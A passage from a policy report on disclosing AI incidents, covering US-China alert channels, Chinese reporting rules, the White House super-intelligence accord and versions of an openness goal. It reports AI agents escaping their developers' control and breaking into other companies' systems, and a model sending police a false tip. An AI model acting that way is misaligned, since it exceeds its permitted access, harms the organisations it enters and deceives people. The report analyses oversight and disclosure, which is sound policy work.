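| Protocols | Unlikely when they record existing knowledge | Very little when both sides already know the material | Avoidable by leaving out security topics | Little direct risk, but countries may bend standards in their own favour |
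| Infrastructure | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Possible, but the other side would probably notice | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Considerable, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Little direct effect | Possible, since ways to draw out a model's best performance can improve it | Likely for tests of hacking ability | Depends on how much access a joint test requires |

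Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against working on the latter two. They based this ranking on judgement rather than measurement, and compared only the risks. Joint evaluations might still be the better choice if they prevented many more accidents, a question the paper leaves to later research.

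Standards for reporting AI incidents are a kind of protocol. Two rival states could agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before one tells the other, and what the report should contain. Each could then compare the other's figures with its own.

Agreeing on a standard form for incident reports is much safer for rival states than exchanging completed reports. A full report on the Hugging Face breach would describe what OpenAI's unreleased models could do and how they got past the company's defences, the kind of information that makes joint evaluations risky. Rivals could therefore agree on a detailed standard for domestic use and send each other only a few lines from each report.

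Verification could make a state's report of an incident more believable. A government that launched a cyberattack might blame an escaped AI agent, so the victim would want proof. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar lack of trust by letting countries fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. AI has no equivalent yet. Methods for checking how a company used its computers are at an early stage, and a log that proved an agent had acted alone might also reveal how the agent worked.

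Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, American research on AI safety has had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most of that research has no foreign co-author.

### The dispute over copied models

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The method is called distillation. A company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without seeing its weights.

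China defends distillation as a normal technique, and its officials reportedly said so to the Americans in talks in July. Developers everywhere do use it, and no law forbids it as such. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build a competitor, so a company can break its contract with them even if the technique is legal.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people who knew the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several reasons.

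The dispute affects incident sharing because a transcript of an incident is also a model's output. A few pages would be of little use for training, but a large archive of an advanced agent's work might be valuable. Giving a competitor a collection like the one Anthropic searched for incidents would be reckless. A warning that an agent has escaped contains nothing a competitor could use to train a model, so American officials can take the accusation seriously and still send warnings.

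### What Chinese companies must report

China's main incident rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, and took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover cybersecurity incidents, including those caused by attacks, software faults and human error, and sort them into four grades of severity. For example, a leak of more than a million people's personal data falls in at least the second-lowest grade.

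Operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident of that grade or higher within one hour, and most other companies within four. They must send a fuller account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Under a kind of safe harbour, a company that took reasonable precautions, responded well and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

These deadlines are far shorter than New York's 72 hours or California's 15 days, but the rules mainly concern damage to an operator's own network and data and were not written for runaway agents. If a Chinese company's agent broke into another firm, the victim might have to report it, but it is less clear whether the developer would. A near miss that damaged nothing would probably not count. Under China's rules for generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must also stop producing it, correct the model and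 tell the authorities, but this duty mostly concerns what a model writes.

Another Chinese rule limits sharing details of software flaws abroad. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their software products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not telling the government promptly.

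Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's rule on reporting software flaws might help Chinese state hackers collect flaws to exploit. China could raise a similar concern about incident reports sent to the NSA. Each country has reason to expect the other's spies to read whatever it sends.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Chinese researchers wrote with help from companies and foreign experts, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The study recommends exchanging information across borders and holding joint exercises.

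### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments began discussing a warning system for AI incidents that threaten national security in September 2026.

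The United States and China announced an agreement after a summit at the White House later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither version defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be to qualify or what each side would tell the other.

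In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

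President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The main result Bessent described afterwards was an agreement that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. He also argued, in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. That week the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

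A technological lead may help Americans defend themselves against Chinese hackers who use AI, but it is much less useful for determining whether a particular break-in was deliberate. The communication channel between the two governments is meant for that purpose, and both can want it to work even while they compete intensely over chips.

The channel will be useful only if each government hears about incidents in its own country. Unless American developers have a clear federal duty to report an escaped agent, Washington might have nothing to pass on. In the Hugging Face case, a hotline could not have carried the news until OpenAI made the connection. If American companies reported late and Chinese companies reported within hours, Beijing might conclude that Washington was hiding something.

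A very short first alert could state that an agent had left its developer's control, when this happened, which kinds of system it might reach, whether it had been stopped, and whom to call. It could leave out the model's design, the transcript and the method of escape. The rival would still learn that a laboratory had a model capable of escaping, but revealing this seems worthwhile to avoid a mistaken retaliation.

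### Other routes between governments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an online monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news reports, so governments outside the OECD, including China's, can also learn from it. But the monitor seldom includes incidents that companies have kept quiet, and it cannot provide earlier warning than the press.

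In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 items that a report might cover, such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved, and marks seven as essential. A country can build the list into its own rules, but the framework neither requires anyone to report nor creates a confidential channel between governments. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of protocol suitable for rivals.

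A network of government AI institutes began work in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The members exchange test methods and run joint tests of models. The first joint test used software from the British and Singaporean institutes. This work could help members recognise a dangerous model, but the network's public output covers testing rather than incidents.

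The EU's AI Act allows a more confidential exchange. Under Article 78(5), the European Commission and EU countries may give confidential information to regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that protects it well enough. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach could in principle reach a foreign regulator this way. The article doesn't require such exchanges, though, and the two sides must first negotiate an agreement, which is much easier to imagine with Britain or Japan than with China.

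Western and Chinese scientists also meet outside government at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where they have discussed ways to verify claims about AI systems. They can work out what an alert should contain and get to know people who may later advise on one, but they cannot speak for their governments in an emergency.

| Route | What passes through it now | What is planned or only possible | Does it include China? |
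|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | No publicly known alerts | Warnings of serious incidents | Yes |
| OECD incident monitor | Incidents already in the news | — | Not a member, but can read it |
| OECD reporting framework | A shared list of items to report | Use of the list in national rules | Not a member, but can copy it |
| Network of AI institutes | Test methods and joint test results | — | Not a founding member |
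| Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act | No publicly known exchanges | Confidential reports to foreign regulators | Only with a confidentiality agreement |
| Expert dialogues | Research ideas and joint statements | — | Yes |

Allies can also share information through older, more secret channels, such as the classified ones through which Britain learned of the weaknesses in current cryptography. The United States would be unlikely to tell China about those weaknesses, since Chinese intelligence services could use them to read American messages. It would have more reason to warn China about an escaped AI agent, because the agent might be attacking China.

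## What changes if openness becomes a national policy goal

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because California's legislators did not foresee an AI agent breaking into another company without hurting anyone. A national goal of openness would not have required a report either, because a goal binds government agencies, not companies. But it would have affected what the agencies asked OpenAI and how much of the answer they published.

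### What a goal adds to rules

A national goal of openness gives officials a default when no law covers whether to disclose an incident. No rule covered whether the State Department should announce that an Anthropic model had filed 20 stray visa applications, and the public learned the number only because an official told Curi and colleagues. With a goal of openness, the department would have announced the incident unless it had a reason not to. It could apply the same default when it buys AI services, through contracts that require sellers to report incidents.

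The default also applies to subjects that legislators have not yet dealt with. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. An agency with an openness goal could start asking for this information before Congress acted, although a company could refuse.

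A national goal of openness can also make agencies justify their own secrecy. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it used, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since developers who knew the government's test questions could train their models to pass. Keeping the list of partners secret is harder to defend. Officials who had to give reasons for secrecy would have to consider the test questions and the partner list separately.

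Incident reports are useless unless somebody reads them, and analysts are easy to cut from a budget because few people notice when they are gone. Making openness a goal in law gives an agency grounds to ask for money to employ them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026). An office that only analysed incidents would be consistent with that request, just as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes without writing rules.

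The public can also use a national goal to judge the government. A White House order of December 2025 made it US policy to keep and extend American dominance in AI, under national rules that impose as little burden as possible. The next section of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which shows that a stated goal can quickly change what government lawyers do. An official who blocks a state's reporting law may be doing well if the goal is dominance, but is doing badly if the goal is openness. A government with both goals would have to explain how it weighed them.

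### How far the United States has gone

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) applies mainly to the government itself. Under its section on incidents, NIST is to work with industry to account for AI in standards, response frameworks and emergency response teams. Raunak and Cihon list "fly-away kits", the portable equipment such teams carry, among the things to update. In response, NIST planned two pieces of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on harm from misuse and malfunction. This work would help organisations respond to incidents but would not require them to disclose any.

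On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
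- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The board committee will "oversee and receive reports" from the internal teams and the auditors, according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, so the reports go to the company's own directors. None of the four layers includes a duty to tell the government, a victim or the public about an incident.

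President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formal self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team can't do much if executives ignore it, which is a good reason to let someone outside the company see the team's findings.

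The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which will end around 12 February 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI's risks to computer systems and infrastructure, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on how companies control their models and answer for them. The last subject could easily include disclosure, but the charter gave companies no new duty.

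On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's pledges, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

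| Federal measure | What it asks for | Does it commit companies to disclose incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Standards and better incident response by agencies | No |
| Accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| Task force's statement, 9 October | Immediate disclosure and repair of any harm | It demands disclosure but names no penalty |
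| Task force's charter, 15 October | A risk report and a 120-day policy review | No |
| Deadlines, 3 December | Dates for the accord's promises | No, but companies must announce their roadmaps |

The task force's statement is the exception, and its effect depends on what officials might do to a company that ignores it. Emil Michael, who is building the federal reporting channel, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat might frighten companies into reporting, but they cannot tell in advance what counts as cooperation, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating companies equally.

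### The European Union, China and Japan

The European Union requires AI companies to report serious incidents, and its regulator can reject an inadequate report. Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the European Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches is not binding. The EU also requires scientists funded by Horizon Europe, its main research programme, to keep their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary".

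China promotes open models but keeps incident reports within the government. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source AI, while companies report incidents to the authorities. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, makes stronger monitoring of AI risks a national goal but does not require officials to publish what they find.

Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 comes closest to a national goal of openness. Transparency in AI research and use is one of its basic principles. Under the law, the government must analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and companies are expected to cooperate. The law has no penalties, so companies can ignore it much as they could ignore the American accord, but the government would need parliament's approval to drop the principle.

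The World Internet Conference studied 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in verification and accountability. Countries seem to find it easier to create an office than to make sure it receives any information.

### Four versions of the goal

"Openness" could mean several policies. The table shows what four of them would have required in two cases from 2026: the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's discovery of a new but impractical attack on lattice cryptography.

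| Version of the goal | Hugging Face breach | Lattice cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open by default | OpenAI publishes its logs, its agents' methods and the earlier warnings, and perhaps the model's weights | Anthropic publishes as soon as it has a result |
| Safety information open, dangerous capabilities guarded | OpenAI publishes the warnings, causes and fixes but withholds the weights and any usable method of attack | Anthropic publishes, because nobody can use the attack |
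| Reports to government only | OpenAI sends a full account to an agency | Anthropic sends its papers to an agency, which decides who else may see them |
| Voluntary disclosure | Nothing | Nothing |

If AI companies had disclosed everything by default, the public might have heard about OpenAI's escaping agents in May or June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI would also have had to publish the flaw it reported privately to a software vendor on 6 July, perhaps before the vendor could fix it. In the lattice case, immediate publication would have left outside experts no time to prepare their assessment. Openness by default would also have applied to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography now in use. A sensible government would make exceptions for cases like these, and with enough exceptions the policy would look much like one that guards dangerous capabilities.

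A policy of guarding dangerous capabilities depends on how officials recognise them. Anthropic's main lattice paper describes an attack on encryption, so an official who sorted papers by subject would have withheld it, while one who asked whether anyone could use the attack would have released it. Asking whether an attack is usable gives a better answer but takes more expertise. The policy also needs deadlines, because without them OpenAI could have published its June warnings a year later and still complied.

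Reporting only to the government is fast, because a company can send a confidential notice before it understands what happened. If companies had been required to report near misses, an agency could have known about OpenAI's problem weeks before the breach. The disadvantage is that everyone else depends on that agency for information. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Under a government-only policy, Anthropic might not have looked unless an official had told it to. Hugging Face would still have needed to warn its customers.

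Reporting only to the government would have been worse in the lattice case, because independent cryptographers could not have publicly confirmed that the standards were safe. The agency deciding what to release might also have been the NSA, which has its own interest in secrecy.

Voluntary disclosure is close to what the United States had in 2026, and its results varied widely. Anthropic handled the lattice papers well, giving the experts two weeks' notice. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the breach on the day it made the connection. But according to Fischer and Presta, when OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its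 investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

A voluntary policy works best for news that is good for the company, such as the lattice papers, which demonstrated Anthropic's skill. It is weakest for news like the Australian breach that embarrassed OpenAI, which is what outsiders most need to know. Guarded openness does better in both test cases, provided that companies must also give the government early, confidential notice. This combination keeps the best part of government-only reporting without leaving the public dependent on an agency's discretion.

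### Useless reports and lawsuits

Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute fellow who warned that reporting could invite lawsuits, also objects to sweeping requirements more generally. He told Bloomberg Government that they would burden developers and lead the government to collect unnecessary information. Disclosure mandates can "backfire", he said, and fail to produce anything very useful. He would prefer a narrower system for critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

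Past disclosure laws partly support his view. In 1986 California voters approved Proposition 65, which makes businesses warn people about chemicals that can cause cancer or birth defects. The warnings now appear in so many places that most people probably ignore them. But that same year Congress made factories publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and reported releases fell by more than 40% over roughly the next decade. Other regulations and changes in how factories estimated their releases explain part of the fall. Still, the published figures let residents and journalists compare one factory with another, which nobody can do with a general warning.

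For AI, this suggests asking for a few comparable facts, such as when an agent exceeded its limits, when staff noticed and what stopped it. Thierer's narrower system has a different weakness, since it would probably resemble the state laws that missed the Hugging Face breach. Even Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, who supports a national database, would require reports only for events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. She would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary.

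Thierer is right that required disclosure can lead to lawsuits, but voluntary disclosure can too. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, though no American law clearly required it to report the breach. A mandate would at least prevent competitors from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet.

### Security and the wrong measure of success

Some officials would argue that national security should come before openness. Confidential reports create little conflict between the two, and the Super Intelligence Force itself calls notification a national security obligation. The conflict is mainly over publication, where security concerns could easily override an openness goal every time. Under President Trump's June order on model reviews, officials may classify the process for deciding which models to cover, and the director of the NSA makes the decision.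 Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give oversight to a civilian-led body, told Nolan that AI governance should be somewhere "it can be seen and questioned".

Security should take priority over openness when publication would help someone cause serious harm. Directive 189 left room for such exceptions, but a vague exception usually lets the agency that wants secrecy decide when it applies. Giving each exception an independent reviewer and an expiry date would make the openness goal harder to ignore. The same checks would stop a company from misusing the dual-use label.

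Another danger is that agencies will judge their success by how many reports they receive instead of what they learn from them, since officials who want a good annual report would prefer the easier measure. An agency whose 10,000 reports led to five repairs would then look 20 times as successful as one whose 500 reports led to 50 repairs, ten times as many.

Better measures would be based on the purpose of the reports. Hoefer expects a body of reports to give evaluators real behaviour to test for, show standards bodies which precautions work, help insurers see which controls reduce risk, and help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. An auditor could ask how many tests or standards changed because of a report, how long each change took, and whether the same failure happened again at another company. Answering these questions takes more work than counting reports, and some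 good reports would lead to no change because they confirmed that a safeguard had worked.

### Free speech and trade secrets

In the United States, forcing a company to speak can violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that the government may, within limits, require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make large social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the requirement forced them to express views on controversial subjects.

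A goal alone does not compel anyone to speak, so the problem arises only when a legislature or agency turns it into a rule. A duty to report an incident's date, the systems affected and the harm would probably be fairly safe, especially if the report went to a regulator. It would be much riskier to require a published opinion on whether a model was "aligned", since experts disagree about what the word means.

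If the government made everything open, it might have to compensate companies for their trade secrets, which the Supreme Court held in 1984 can be property. The weights of a leading model could be worth billions of dollars. The government could avoid this by offering contracts or research grants to companies that agree to publish, but a company with enough private money could turn them down.

### The cost to small developers

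Small developers would find reporting harder to afford. A compliance team that cost $500,000 a year would take 5% of revenue at a company that earned $10 million, but 0.005% at one that earned $10 billion. Existing laws reduce this problem by applying mainly to companies that train very large models. A government could also accept a short notice from a small company and have official investigators do most of the analysis if the incident was serious. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because their agents can also cause serious incidents, such as breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

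Secrecy can harm small developers more than disclosure does. Nolan found that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing on the White House review framework. Smaller and open-source laboratories feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, and they could not plan for requirements they had not seen. Thierer, a critic of disclosure mandates for companies, also objected to the framework as a licensing system designed in secret, so critics of such mandates can still want more openness from the government.

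Other critics think companies should have to do more than disclose. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball. Disclosure alone does not stop a dangerous test, and a government could use it as an easy substitute for rules. But it would be hard to write good rules or decide who was liable without knowing what had happened.

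### Whether a means can be a national goal

People who want AI companies to disclose incidents mostly want safer systems, companies that answer for their mistakes, and faster scientific progress. One could therefore argue that a government should adopt those aims directly and use openness only when it helps.

However, governments often make a means into a goal. Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2% a year, although people ultimately want a stable and prosperous economy. The target is useful because officials can measure inflation every month and the public can see when the central bank misses it. AI safety is hard to measure because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. It is much easier to check whether a company told a victim about an incident within three days.

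Openness is a good policy goal only while it serves its purposes, which include safety and scientific progress. Publishing a way of monitoring a company's AI agents usually serves both. Publishing an attack on encryption that people still use might help science but endanger everyone's messages. A law that simply required agencies to maximise openness would lead them to the wrong decision in that case. The law should therefore name the purposes of openness and, when they conflict, put preventing serious harm to the public ahead of speeding up research.

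A government could also treat telling the people affected by an incident as an obligation in its own right, while judging the publication of research by its effects. When an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in a murder case, the police were entitled to know that a machine had written it, even if nobody learned anything useful from the episode. An organisation is likewise entitled to know that an AI agent has entered its systems.

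If safety were the only stated goal, an agency could keep every report secret, announce that AI had become safer, and give the public no way to check.
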